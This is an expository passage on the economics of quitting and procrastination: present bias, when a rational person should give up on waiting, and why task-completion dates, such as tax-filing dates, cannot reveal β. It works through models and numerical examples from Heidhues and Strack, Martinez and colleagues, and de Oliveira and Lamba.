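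Now suppose a college introduces tutoring, which raises the stronger students' chance of graduating to 95 per cent and the weaker students' to 55 per cent. Everyone enrols, and five of the stronger students and 45 of the weaker ones drop out. The dropout rate rises to 25 per cent, even though every student's prospects have improved and 150 students graduate instead of 90. If the government then cut student aid until only those with at least a 75 per cent chance of graduating found enrolment worthwhile, the dropout rate would fall to 5 per cent, but the number of graduates would fall to 95. Someone who judged policy only by the dropout rate would abolish student aid. Manski concludes that we cannot tell from the dropout rate alone whether people made the right decisions about enrolling.

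He limits the argument to schooling that people choose. The law requires teenagers to attend high school, so those who drop out may never have thought it worth starting. He adds, in *The coming debate on postsecondary student aid policy* (Manski 1989), that students may also finish one stage only for the right to try the next. If a high school diploma barely raises wages but a college education raises them a great deal, the diploma's worth to a sixteen-year-old is almost entirely option value, and she has reason to stay in school only if she expects to be able to pay for college.

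The argument also assumes that students judge their chances correctly on average, and the dropout rate doesn't reveal whether they do.

Differences in patience can affect who drops out, even among students who judge their work equally well. In one version of Fischer's term-paper model, a student learns how many hours the writing will take only after doing the reading. She finishes if the writing takes fewer hours than some cut-off and drops the course if it takes more. An impatient student has a lower cut-off because the penalty for dropping the course, such as a summer spent retaking it, lies in the future and counts for less. She also does the reading more slowly, so she has less time left for the writing.

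Fischer uses this to question an earlier claim that students who miss deadlines must be worse at estimating how long their work will take. They may estimate as well as other students but be willing to give up more often. Fischer also finds that the possibility of giving up can slow an impatient student from the start, because the student has less reason to hurry through the reading for a paper she may never write. Some students in the survey said they put work off because they feared failure, which is a sensible reason in Fischer's model.

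### When waiting longer means waiting longer still

Sometimes a task consists only of waiting, and the person learns only that the result has not yet come. Whether they should give up depends on how much longer they can expect to wait, given how long they have waited already.

Suppose a reward is worth r, each minute of waiting costs c, and h is the chance that the reward arrives in the next minute if it hasn't arrived yet. Waiting another minute is worthwhile if h × r is at least c. If h rises with time, anyone who was right to start waiting should keep waiting until the reward arrives. If h falls with time, they should wait until h × r drops below c and then leave.

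For example, suppose a reply is worth 10 to someone, and each minute she waits for it subtracts 1. Half of all replies come after one, two, three or four minutes, each equally likely, and the other half take forty minutes. She expects to wait about 21 minutes, so always waiting for the reply would lose her 11.25 on average. Waiting at most four minutes would gain her 1.75 on average. If no reply has come by then, she knows she has 36 minutes to go, so she leaves. Her preferences have not changed, only her estimate of the remaining wait, though to an observer she seems to have lost patience with something she wanted four minutes earlier.

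If the reply were instead equally likely to come at any minute from the first to the tenth, she would expect to wait five and a half minutes at first but only three and a half more after four had passed, so she would have even better reason to stay.

Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, applied this reasoning to callers on hold, who can't see how many people are ahead of them. Each caller weighs the burden of waiting against the benefit of service, given the waiting times that result when everyone else does the same. They found that in an ordinary queue a rational caller either hangs up at once or never does, because having already waited a while doesn't mean the remaining wait is likely to be longer. Callers waited for some time and then hung up only when the model allowed for possible unusual congestion or a fault in the system. In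 that case, a long wait suggests that a fault is more likely, and at some point it is best to give up.

The psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable extended the idea to self-control. In *Rational temporal predictions can underlie apparent failures to delay gratification* (2013), they asked people to predict how much longer various events would take, given how long they had already waited. In several kinds of situation, the longer people had waited, the longer they expected the remaining wait to be. Someone with such beliefs does best to wait for a limited time and then quit. McGuire and Kable argue that this could explain why some children fail the "marshmallow test", in which a child can have one treat now or two if she waits for an adult to return at an unstated time. A child who gives in after several minutes may have concluded that the adult is not coming soon.

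*Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012) tested whether people use the delays they have experienced to decide how long to keep waiting. Participants waited for rewards in settings where persistence either paid off or cost them money. Nobody told them which setting they were in, but they learned it from the delays and adjusted how long they waited.

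Later researchers have used versions of this task, which *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* describes in detail. A participant sees a token worth nothing, which becomes worth ten cents after a random delay. She can sell it at any time, and a new one appears about two seconds after the sale. She has seven minutes to earn as much as she can, so waiting for one token leaves less time to try others.

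In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants waited for tokens to pay off under two patterns of delay. In one, all delays within a range were equally likely, so the token became more likely to pay off the longer they waited. In the other, most delays were short and a few were very long, so a long wait suggested that much more waiting remained. At any given moment, participants were about three times as likely to quit with the second pattern as with the first. The second pattern also let them earn money faster, which gave them another good reason to move on, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two reasons.

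People adjust how long they wait in the right direction, but they don't stop at the best time. In *When to quit*, a study that included people with depression, the most profitable strategy was to give up on a token after three seconds. Excluding tokens they dropped immediately, participants waited on average two to three seconds longer than that, about twice as long as they should have. Present bias would have made them give up too early. Persistence also depends on more than the pattern of delays. In *Effects of dopamine and serotonin on persistence for delayed rewards in humans*, Lempert, Zaneski and colleagues (2026) gave 42 young adults a drug that raises serotonin and found that they waited longer for rewards than after a placebo, when the analysis adjusted for anxiety and session order.

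These experiments involve seconds of idle waiting and a few cents at a time. They show that people can treat elapsed time as information and change their behaviour accordingly. But a novelist in the third year of a book has seen far fewer examples of how long books take, and she gets feedback much more slowly.

### What quitting requires

All the models of quitting in this section require that people be uncertain when they start a task and learn something new before they finish it. If the woman learned the cost of her repair before she started or after she finished, she would not quit partway.

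- If she knows from the beginning that the repair will cost 2, she starts and finishes. If she knows that it will cost 12, she never starts.
- If she learns the cost before opening the engine, she starts only in the good case and always finishes.
- If she learns the cost only when the final bill arrives, she has nothing to react to along the way. She has to judge the project as a whole, and since it is worth −1 she never starts.

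For her to quit, the news also has to be bad enough that the remaining cost exceeds the entire reward, because the money already spent no longer counts. If the repair could cost 2 or 6, learning that it will cost 6 would disappoint her, but she would still finish, because the bike would be worth 7. The news may instead lower the reward, as it does for the gym member who breaks a leg, or it may be only that time has passed.

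A person with correct expectations will rarely quit much more often than she expects to. Half of the people who start a project like the motorbike will abandon it, so a person who starts ten such projects should abandon about five. The chance that she abandons nine or more is only about 1%. Someone who does so has probably misjudged the odds, has present bias, or keeps choosing projects that are worse than she thinks.

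The woman on the evening course valued her certificate at seventy hours of work and had fifty hours left when she quit. If she had no present bias, she must have learned something in the first month that raised the remaining work above seventy hours, lowered the certificate's value below fifty, or changed both enough that the work exceeded the value. The college's records would show only that she enrolled, handed in one assignment and left.

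## Whether completion dates can reveal present bias

Many people act at the last minute, and economists have often taken this as a sign of present bias. If a job takes an hour whichever day it is done, a patient, time-consistent person gains almost nothing by leaving it until the deadline, whereas someone with present bias gains a little relief every day she waits. Frakes and Wasserman reasoned this way about patent examiners, who must process a quota of applications and finish many of them close to the deadline. Brown and Previtero classed people who chose a health plan just before the deadline as procrastinators, and looked for similar behaviour in their other financial decisions.

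The argument assumes that the cost is the same every day. If costs vary, a consistent person also waits, as the woman with the form did, and accepts higher costs as the deadline approaches. Bunching at the deadline is then compatible with both explanations. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, proved that in one standard setting β cannot be worked out from completion dates, however many there are.

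### The value of waiting

Heidhues and Strack made it as easy as they could for an observer to detect present bias from completion dates. In their model, a person can do a task once, on any day from 1 to T. If she hasn't done it by the end of day T, she pays a known penalty, which is zero for an optional task and infinite for a compulsory one. Each day she learns her payoff from doing the task that day, which for most chores is negative. The payoffs on different days are independent and come from the same distribution F, which she knows and the observer doesn't. She discounts by the beta-delta formula, and her belief about her own future β can take any value. The observer knows the exact probability that she does the task on each day, as if he had watched an unlimited number of people just like her.

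Completion dates cannot reveal present bias unless the distribution of the task's cost is the same every day. If the distribution can change, an observer can explain any record by supposing that the task costs either 0 or 1, and that the chance of its costing 0 on a given day equals that day's completion hazard. People would then produce the same record whatever their β.

She does the task on day t if the payoff is higher than vₜ, the value she puts on waiting. On the last day, v is the discounted penalty. On earlier days, for a sophisticated person,

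vₜ = βδ ∫ z dF(z) + δ F(vₜ₊₁) vₜ₊₁,

where the integral covers all payoffs z above vₜ₊₁, and F(vₜ₊₁) is the chance that tomorrow's payoff is no higher than that. The first term covers the case in which she does the task tomorrow, and discounts the payoff by βδ. The second covers the case in which she waits again. It has no extra β because vₜ₊₁ already includes one. Someone who is naive or partially naive predicts tomorrow's choice from her believed β, so in her case the dividing line between acting and waiting tomorrow is vₜ₊₁ multiplied by her believed β and divided by her actual β.

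Suppose a woman must file a form within three days, and the cost of filing each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. She is naive, with β = 0.8 and δ = 1. On the second day, she expects a cost of 5 if she waits, which she discounts to 4, so she files if that day's cost is below 4. On the first day, she believes she will be consistent from tomorrow on and expects an average cost of 3.75 if she waits. She discounts this to 3, so she files if that day's cost is below 3. Her completion hazard is therefore 30 per cent on the first day, 40 per cent on the second and 100 per cent on the third. If she were sophisticated, it would be 30.4 per cent on the first day and the same on the others. If she were consistent, it would be 37.5, 50 and 100 per cent.

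The hazard rises in all three cases, and Heidhues and Strack prove that it never falls for anyone in their model, whatever her β, δ and believed β. The reason is simple when the task is always unpleasant. Someone who waits on the day before the deadline will do the task on the last day only if that feels less bad than the penalty, and otherwise she will incur the penalty later. Either way, the burden is a day further off than it will be on the last day, so waiting is at least as attractive to her now as it will be then. The same argument applies to each earlier day, so the value of waiting falls over time and the chance that a day's payoff exceeds it rises. For the same reason, nobody in this model wants an earlier deadline.

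Even if the hazard (the share of remaining people who finish on a given day) rises every day, the number of people who finish need not, because fewer people are left. With hazards of 30, 40 and 100 per cent, 30 per cent of all people finish on the first day, 28 per cent on the second and 42 per cent on the third.

### Any rising record fits any β

Heidhues and Strack then prove the converse. For any record in which the hazard never falls, and any values of β and δ, some distribution of payoffs produces exactly that record. This holds for both sophisticated and fully naive people, though the distribution may differ between them. An observer therefore cannot infer either β or δ from the dates, even if he already knows the other.

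In the three-day form, the naive woman's record could equally well have come from either of two consistent women who face different costs.

| Person | Cost of filing on any day | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, β 0.8 | Anything from 0 to 10, equally likely | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Consistent | 0 (30% chance), 5 (10%) or 10 (60%) | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Consistent | 0.8 (30% chance), 4.0 (10%) or 7.2 (60%) | 30% | 40% | 100% |

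With costs of 0, 5 and 10, the average cost on the last day is 6.5, so on the second day a consistent woman files if that day's cost is 0 or 5. On the first day, she expects a cost of 4.4 if she waits, so she files only if that day's cost is 0. Anyone with a β above about 0.77 would behave the same way with these costs, whether naive or sophisticated.

For a sophisticated person, the general proof builds the distribution directly.

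1. Choose any β, δ and penalty, and take the recorded hazards p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_T. The penalty fixes the value of waiting on the last day.
2. Let the payoff take only T + 2 values. One equals the value of waiting on each of the T days, one is lower than all of these and one is higher.
3. Give the payoff equal to vₜ a probability of pₜ₊₁ − pₜ. She turns this payoff down on day t, when it only matches the value of waiting, and accepts it on day t + 1, when the value of waiting has fallen. The hazard therefore rises by the right amount.
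4. With these probabilities, the recursion becomes a set of linear equations for the values of waiting, and Heidhues and Strack show that it has a solution.

A falling hazard would make one of the probabilities in step 3 negative, so the method works only for records in which the hazard rises or stays level.

For a fully naive person, the proof starts with a guess at all the values of waiting. It spreads the required probabilities evenly between neighbouring values, then calculates how much she would value waiting if her payoffs came from that distribution. A better distribution makes waiting look better to her, so higher guesses give higher results, and Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some guess equals its own result. This step can fail for a partly naive person, because a better distribution can make waiting look worse to her. The theorem that hazards rise still applies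 to her, but its converse does not.

The observer can't rule out odd distributions by finding out the average cost and how much it varies. In the last row of the table, costs of 0.8, 4.0 and 7.2 have the same average and standard deviation, apart from rounding, as costs spread evenly from 0 to 10. Heidhues and Strack prove that such a match is always possible if the task is compulsory or the observer doesn't know the penalty. Adding the same amount to every cost, or multiplying every cost by the same number, doesn't change what a patient, consistent person does, so the observer can adjust the average and the spread freely. Any estimate of β then depends on finer features of the distribution, such as whether it is symmetric. The results still hold if the observer allows only distributions with a continuous density.

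### Estimates that follow the assumed costs

People with very different values of β can have nearly the same pattern of completion dates even when their costs follow ordinary distributions. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine, and failing to pay costs them 5. One is consistent, and the other is sophisticated with a β of 0.8. For both, the cost of paying follows a log-normal distribution, which allows only positive costs and has a long tail of high ones. The median cost is about 2.7 for the consistent person and about 1.6 for the other, whose costs vary more. Their hazards differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both are about 73 per cent on the last day.

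In the second example, the observer guesses the wrong distribution. A consistent person with a δ of 1 has five days to do a task, and her payoffs are uniformly distributed, so all values within a range are equally likely. The observer knows her exact hazards, her δ, and the mean and standard deviation of her payoffs, but not that the distribution is uniform. He tries other distributions that economists commonly use and picks the β that best fits the hazards under each.

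| Assumed distribution | Estimated β if naive | Estimated β if sophisticated | Squared error, naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the true one) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.002 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.008 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.040 |

An analyst who leaves out the uniform distribution and picks the best-fitting of the others will conclude that a perfectly consistent person is naive, with a β of about 0.82. The mistake would be hard to see from the fit, because the normal and uniform distributions make the observed completion dates almost equally likely. Judging by the likelihoods that Heidhues and Strack report, the analyst would need data on roughly a hundred thousand people or more to detect the difference.

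Even with 30 or 60 days of data, the observer's estimates of β are well below 1. When the person really is naive with a β of 0.9, the observer again underestimates β, and the error grows with the number of days.

### Asking what she would pay to be rid of the task

Heidhues and Strack next suppose that the observer also learns how much the person values waiting on each day. If the task is a tax return, the observer could ask what she would pay to have someone else file it immediately, with no trouble to her. If she is waiting for a day when the task is less of a burden, the value of waiting should fall quickly as the remaining days run out. Present bias gives her a reason to delay that doesn't depend on how many days are left, so if that is why she waits, the value should fall more slowly.

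They use this idea to derive inequalities that determine which values of β and δ fit the data, for a sophisticated person whose satisfaction rises in proportion to money. The method doesn't compare payments on different dates, so it avoids O'Donoghue and Rabin's objection to measuring present bias with money.

Estimating β from completion dates and what people would pay to be rid of a task takes a lot of data, however. The naive woman with the form would pay the equivalent of 3 on the first day and 4 on the second to be rid of it. A consistent woman whose costs are 0.9 (with a 30 per cent chance), 3.3 (10 per cent) or about 5.7 (60 per cent) would pay the same amounts and file with the same hazards. In Heidhues and Strack's example of the consistent person with uniform payoffs, five days of data and a known δ of 1 are compatible with any β between 0.82 and 1.28. Twenty days of data give a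 close estimate of β if δ is known, but if it isn't, a β of 0.84 still can't be ruled out. The observer also needs the exact value of waiting on every day, which in practice means asking a different but identical person each day.

### Costs that drift, with no deadline

Heidhues and Strack's theorem requires each day's cost to be independent of the previous day's. Hyndman and Bisin use a model in which costs drift and there is no deadline. They study the limit in which "now" lasts only an instant, so a person discounts everything after that instant by β.

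In this limit, a sophisticated person behaves exactly like a consistent person whose reward is βV instead of V. If a consistent person would act once the cost fell to 54 per cent of the reward, a sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 would act at about 43 per cent. Completion dates depend on β and V only through their product, so an observer who doesn't know how much she values the task can't use them to tell a reward of 100 and a β of 0.8 from a reward of 80 and a β of 1.

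A naive person never acts unless the cost is zero. Doing the task now, at cost x, is worth βV − x to her. If a consistent person would do the task at this cost, the naive person expects to do it herself an instant later, which is worth β(V − x) because the cost then falls in the future. Waiting is better by (1 − β)x, which is positive whenever x is. She also waits whenever a consistent person would. Completion dates could contradict this prediction, since a single task done at a positive cost would rule her out. But the prediction depends on "now" lasting only an instant. If it lasted a day, she might act when the cost was low enough.

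With a deadline, a naive person in this limit always waits until the last moment, and Hyndman and Bisin argue that the resulting spike separates people with present bias from consistent ones. It does so only if the observer knows how the required effort varies from day to day. Suppose people have thirty days to file a compulsory form, and each day there is a 1 in 100 chance that filing takes no effort; otherwise it takes an effort of 10. Patient, consistent people wait for an effortless day, and about three quarters of them file on the last day.

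### The tax-filing estimates

In *Procrastination in the Field* (2017), Martinez, Meier and Sprenger tried to estimate present bias from real completion dates. They studied 22,526 tax returns filed from 2005 to 2008 at free tax-help centres for low-income households in Boston. The average refund was about $1,420, which gave people a reason to file early, yet about 9 per cent filed in the last seven days before the deadline.

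Martinez and colleagues modelled when time-consistent people would file their taxes, then measured how far actual filing departed from the model. Filing has a fixed cost, plus or minus a random amount that changes daily, and the refund arrives 14 days later by direct deposit or 21 days later by cheque. The random amount is the difference between two draws from an extreme-value distribution, one for filing and one for waiting, which makes the hazards easy to calculate. Everyone has the same δ and fixed cost, and predicts the future correctly on average.

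In the model without present bias, the best-fitting daily discount factor, δ, was 0.536. At that rate, a refund of $1,420 two weeks away is worth about 23 cents today. Even someone this impatient should have filed earlier than people did. The model predicted that 0.65 per cent of filers would file on each of the last seven days, but 1.18 per cent did, about 80 per cent more. When Martinez and colleagues fixed δ at a more normal level, the estimated cost of filing rose to over $2,000. They found that a fairly small degree of present bias fits the filing dates better, with reasonable values for the other parameters. They estimated that about 71 per cent of people who filed in the last week had probably procrastinated.

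The difference between two extreme-value draws follows a logistic distribution. In Heidhues and Strack's example, an observer who assumed that distribution estimated a consistent person's β at about 0.76. Martinez and colleagues' main model also fixes the size of the shocks, so that the cost of filing typically varies by less than two dollars from day to day. A consistent person therefore gains almost nothing by waiting for a better day. Martinez and colleagues tried other sizes of shock and other assumptions about people's preferences, and report that these led to implausible values. After seeing Heidhues and Strack's work, they also developed a way to re-estimate the model with different distributions. Such checks can show that particular alternatives fail, but Heidhues and Strack's theorem implies that a consistent person could produce any rising hazard under some distribution of costs.

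Two further tests use more than the filing dates, so the theorem doesn't settle them. In 2008, the US government sent most taxpayers a stimulus payment, which ranged from $300 to $1,200 for this group. Filing early didn't bring the payment any sooner, but official information could easily have made people think it did. Those who qualified filed about two days earlier than they otherwise would have. The consistent model with a δ of 0.536 predicts no response, because its filers hardly care about money a few weeks away, while the model with present bias predicts the response well. The journal version of *Procrastination in the Field* (2023) concludes that present bias is necessary for accurate predictions of this kind. The test rules out the consistent model's very impatient filers, but not patient filers whose costs vary in some other way, who might also respond to the payment.

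In the other test, 1,114 filers at one centre made 22 choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Martinez and colleagues classed 32 per cent of them as present-biased because they were more patient when choosing between payments six and seven months away than between payments now and in a month. Relative to the consistent model's prediction, these people filed later than the others did, and the gap was widest near the deadline. Being short of cash might explain their choices, but it should also have made them file sooner to get their refunds. One weakness is that people made these choices when they came to file, so late filers answered later in the season, when their finances may have been different.

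### Choices that respond to the future

Another way to estimate β is to watch how people respond when their prospects change but the immediate payoff stays the same. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people who choose repeatedly among several actions in partly observed circumstances. They confirm that, without further restrictions, any β and δ can fit any set of choices, because the observer can always adjust how much people are assumed to enjoy each action in each situation.

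They then assume that he knows of situations in which an action is equally enjoyable now but leads to different futures. Margarine is one of their examples. The price of a rival brand doesn't affect how much a shopper enjoys the brand she buys today, but it may affect what she pays later, because people tend to stick with a brand once they have bought it. If she takes rival prices into account when choosing, the strength of her response shows how much she cares about the future.

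With two such comparisons over at least three periods, only a limited number of pairs of β and δ can fit. In a simple three-period case, the response in the second period gives the product βδ, because only one period is left. The response in the first period depends on both later periods, which lets the observer separate β from δ.

In practice, completion dates separate β from δ only weakly. Abbring and colleagues simulated 100 data sets of a million people each, with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5. The estimates of β and δ varied widely, but their product stayed close to 0.4. A model that assumed no present bias estimated δ at 0.40. In nearly every part of the equations, β and δ appear only as a product, so a lower value of one can make up for a higher value of the other. An observer who knew δ from another source could calculate β from the product, which is also why knowing δ helps so much in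 Heidhues and Strack's method.

Abbring and colleagues' result also requires that people are sophisticated and that the observer knows the distribution of the random part of their payoffs. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of data can't show whether the observer has chosen the right distribution. Heidhues and Strack don't assume a particular distribution, and a task with the same payoff distribution every day offers no comparison like the one between rival prices. The two results are therefore compatible. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking directly for changes of mind, or for people's willingness to restrict their future choices, instead of relying on such comparisons.

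### Records that fall outside the theorem

Some records of completion dates don't fit Heidhues and Strack's model, but this alone doesn't show whether people have present bias. If half of a group always acts on the first of three days and the other half always acts on the last, the share of remaining people who act is 50 per cent on the first day, 0 on the second and 100 per cent on the third. No single person in the model could produce this pattern, but a mixture of people could, with or without present bias.

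Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting from Task-Completion Data*, show that forgetting can also make the hazard fall. If people gradually forget a parking ticket, fewer of those who haven't paid still remember it, so the hazard drops in weeks when no deadline is near. Forgetting can therefore explain delay without varying costs or present bias.

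Heffetz and colleagues also consider tasks with several deadlines, such as paying parking tickets in New York, where the penalty increases in stages. The hazard rises before each deadline and drops just after it, so Heidhues and Strack's proof doesn't apply. To test whether the extra deadlines help reveal present bias, they calculated the hazards of a consistent person with deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60 and a $20 penalty for missing each. They then gave a naive person a β of 0.8 and adjusted her costs to match those hazards. When they reduced her highest possible cost from about $1,500 to about $1,100, the two sets of hazards became too similar for any realistic data set to distinguish. The result was almost the same for a sophisticated person. These are numerical examples, not a proof, but Heffetz and colleagues assumed a simple family of cost distributions, which should have made β easier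 to find.

The theorem doesn't cover tasks whose benefits start as soon as they are done, like the projects in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. Heidhues and Strack note that a person who foresees her present bias might want an earlier deadline for such a task, so her choice of deadline could reveal something that her completion dates don't. The theorem also excludes tasks whose cost depends on the date, such as a form that is easier to file once the office has sent the right documents.

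Heffetz and colleagues suggest varying a task's effort and its monetary cost separately. A patient, consistent person should react equally to an extra $10 worth of effort today and an extra $10 fine later, while someone with a β of 0.8 should treat the fine as if it were $8. But researchers can seldom measure how much the effort has changed, because people feel it privately.

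## Which patterns of starting and quitting a time-consistent agent can reproduce

An observer can learn little about present bias from the dates on which people finish a single task. A project with several stages shows more, because the observer also sees who started, how much work each person did and who stopped. Time-consistent people could still have produced much of this record, if we allow that they may have learned things the observer didn't see.

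### One person who starts and stops

In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) ask when information received over time could justify a person's choices. In their model, she makes several choices, and before each one she may learn something about the state of the world, meaning the facts that determine how well her actions turn out. An observer knows what every course of action would be worth to her in every state, but not what she believed at the start or what she learned later. He checks whether any starting beliefs and information would give a time-consistent person with correct expectations some chance of doing what she did.

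In their first example, a chief executive can invest in a project twice, at a cost of 1 each time. Investing both times returns 4 if conditions turn out well and nothing if they don't.

| Conditions | Never invests | Invests once, then pulls back | Invests twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

An executive who invests in one round and then quits ends up worse off than if she had never invested, whatever the conditions. She may have invested because of good news before the first round and quit because of bad news before the second, rather than through incompetence.

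To find out which choices no news could justify, de Oliveira and Lamba imagine advising someone without seeing her information. The advice can depend on what she has done and what she is about to do, but not on what she will do later, because she may not know that yet. They prove that no flow of information can justify a course of action if and only if one such piece of advice

- would have made her better off in every state, if she was going to take that course, and
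- would not have made her worse off in any state, whatever else she was going to do.

The advice "don't invest" meets the first condition for an executive who will pull back. It fails the second because nobody can distinguish her in the first round from an executive who will invest twice, and that executive would lose 2 by following the advice in good conditions. No other advice meets both conditions, so news can justify pulling back.

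The prospect of learning something new can't justify every delay. Suppose a firm must choose between two technologies, one worth 5 and the other 3, without knowing which is which. It can wait before choosing, but waiting multiplies the payoff by some factor below 1. If it tosses a coin now, it gets 4 on average, whichever technology is better. If it waits, it gets at most 5 times the factor. So when the factor is below 0.8, nothing the firm could learn would make waiting sensible.

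The woman on the evening course quit with fifty hours of work left on a certificate worth seventy hours to her. If an observer is certain of both numbers, no news can justify her decision, because finishing would have gained her twenty hours whatever she learned. If he allows even a small chance that the project would take more than seventy hours, learning this could justify quitting. In general, news can justify quitting a two-stage project if the last stage isn't worth doing in some possible state and the reward is worth more than all the work in another. Nearly every real project meets both conditions, so an observer can infer almost nothing about a person's β from one decision to quit.

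### How many people can quit

Unlikely bad news can explain why one time-consistent person quits a project, but not why most of a large group do. Suppose many people start separate projects of the same kind, and a share q of them quit. Starting costs each person c, a half-finished project is worth nothing, and a finished one is worth at most R.

1. Everyone who starts pays c.
2. Only a share 1 − q finish, and each of them gains at most R. The average gain from starting is therefore at most (1 − q)R − c.
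3. If people have correct expectations, they expect this average gain when they start, and a consistent person starts only if she doesn't expect to lose.
4. So (1 − q)R is at least c, which means that

q ≤ 1 − c/R.

In Kleinberg and Oren's smallest example of abandonment, the first step costs c = 1 and the reward is R = 7, so at most six sevenths of consistent people (about 86 per cent) can quit. The share reaches that limit only if finishing costs nothing for one person in seven and is not worth doing for the other six. If finishing always costs at least k, a person who finishes gains at most R − k, and the limit falls to 1 − c/(R − k). The second step in the example costs 4, and if it can never cost less, at most two thirds can quit.

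The executive also pays 1 to start and gains at most 3 by going on, and de Oliveira and Lamba find the same limit of two thirds for her. A firm that follows the advice "never invest" saves 1 if it would have pulled back and loses at most 2 if it would have invested twice. The advice therefore leaves firms better off on average once more than two thirds of them would pull back. Exactly two thirds could sensibly pull back if a third of projects were good and every firm learned after the first round whether its own was. On the evening course, where the first month takes ten hours and the project at least fifty, the limit is one half.

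The limit on the share of people who start and then quit is lower when they quit later. If the reward is 7 and nobody quits before spending 3, at most four sevenths can quit.

Naive people can exceed the limit, since everyone with a β of one half starts Kleinberg and Oren's project and then quits. But a group can include many such people and stay below the limit. If β is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 36 per cent of those who start the project quit, and consistent people with ordinary bad luck could match that share.

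### What loosens the limit

The limit disappears if the first stage is worth doing for its own sake. Suppose a person who quits keeps something worth b, such as the French she learned before dropping a language course. The limit becomes (R − c)/(R − b). If c = 1 and R = 7, increasing b from 0 to 0.5 raises the limit from 86 to 92 per cent, and once b reaches 1, everyone can sensibly quit.

The observer may also not know how much the reward is worth. If a share q quit, he can conclude only that the reward must be worth at least c/(1 − q) to consistent people who judge their chances correctly. If 95 of every 100 novelists give up after 200 hours, for example, a finished novel would have to be worth at least 4,000 hours of a novelist's time, which some might say it is. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's dissertation example, a consistent student is right to leave more than nine in ten of her ideas undeveloped,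 because a finished dissertation can be worth almost 10,000 units of effort.

The limit also assumes that people's news is unrelated. De Oliveira and Lamba point out that if every firm faces the same conditions and hears the same news, all of them may invest and then pull back. If a government abolishes a licence while a thousand people are studying for it, all thousand may quit. As long as their news is unrelated, people can learn in different ways, whether by working or by waiting, without affecting the limit. But De Oliveira and Lamba's theorem does assume that news arrives whatever a person does, which isn't true of the woman who has to open the engine to learn what the repair will cost.

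Mistaken beliefs can remove the limit on the quitting rate. If people think they have a 50 per cent chance of finishing when their real chance is 5 per cent, a reward of 7 seems to be worth 3.5 in advance. They all pay 1 to start, and 95 per cent quit. A quitting rate above the limit is evidence that people lack consistent preferences, correct expectations or both, but it doesn't show which.

### Quitting when nothing was learned

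A time-consistent person who learns nothing new finishes what she starts. Quitting without new information would therefore be the most direct sign of present bias, but it is hard to show that she learned nothing new. She may have found the work duller than she expected or heard of a better course, and an observer has no record of either.

An observer could instead ask people beforehand whether they would want to finish or quit at the second stage, and ask again when they get there. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) study such data in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, assuming that the observer knows exactly how often people give each later answer but not how strongly they feel. For a choice between two options, they prove that the answers contradict time consistency only if everyone's ranking reverses. Suppose everyone says beforehand that they would want to finish, and 99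 per cent later prefer to quit. A time-consistent person could still have produced this record if quitting turned out slightly better in 99 cases out of 100 and finishing enormously better in the other. Similarly, the limit on the share of quitters, 1 − c/R, approaches 100 per cent as the possible reward grows.

Strack and Taubinsky conclude that such a test can be informative if nothing is uncertain, but shows little if much can change between the two answers. An experimenter can reduce this uncertainty by fixing the amount of work, fixing the pay and keeping the gap short. Some will remain, because people's moods and other commitments still change.

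A better method is to ask for prices. In the published version of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that an observer can detect inconsistency when people can "price out" their preferences using something whose value to them doesn't change between the two answers, such as money in the distant future. In Kleinberg and Oren's example, the observer could ask people with one step left how much of that money would make quitting as good as finishing.

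- A consistent person who expects the last step to cost 4 and the reward to be 7 answers 3 in advance. When the time comes, news may have changed one person's answer to 6 and another's to 0, but if their expectations were correct, the average is still 3.
- A person with a β of one half also answers 3 in advance, because the work, the reward and the money are all in the future. At the last step, the work counts as 4 and the reward as 3.5. She is half a unit worse off if she finishes, and since later money also counts at half, her answer is −1. She would pay 1 to be let off.

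Unobserved news can't explain a fall in the average price across many people whose luck is independent. Initial overoptimism could explain it, because people who underestimated the work would also lower their price when they saw how much there was.

### The order of the work

A time-consistent person who knows all the costs cares only about the present value of the whole project. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that moving effort between stages without changing that value therefore cannot affect whether she starts or finishes. The same change can affect whether a person with present bias does so. An experimenter could offer the evening course with the same sixty hours of work divided in different ways. The table shows what happens when the certificate is worth seventy hours and people don't discount the future apart from any present bias.

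| Hours in month 1, then month 2 | Consistent person | Naive person with a β of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, then 50 | Joins and finishes | Joins, then quits |
| 20, then 40 | Joins and finishes | Joins and finishes |
| 30, then 30 | Joins and finishes | Doesn't join |

The naive person values the certificate at 49 hours throughout. In the last version, the work feels like 30 + 21 = 51 hours from the start, so she does not join. A sophisticated person with the same β would not join the first version either, but would otherwise behave as the naive person does.

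The test assumes that people learn nothing along the way. If they do learn, a time-consistent person also cares about the order of the costs. Suppose the restored motorbike is worth £550 instead of £700, and nothing else changes. Opening the engine gains its owner ½ × £350 − £100 = £75 on average, so she starts, and half the time she quits. Now suppose the garage wants £200 of the repair bill in advance, so that she pays £300 at the beginning and then either nothing more or £1,000. The total cost in each case is unchanged, but starting would now lose her £25 on average, so she doesn't start. Like O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive person, she starts the version with the cheap first stage and often abandons it, but refuses the version with the expensive first stage. Anyone who may quit has a good reason to leave costs until late, because quitting avoids the costs not yet paid.

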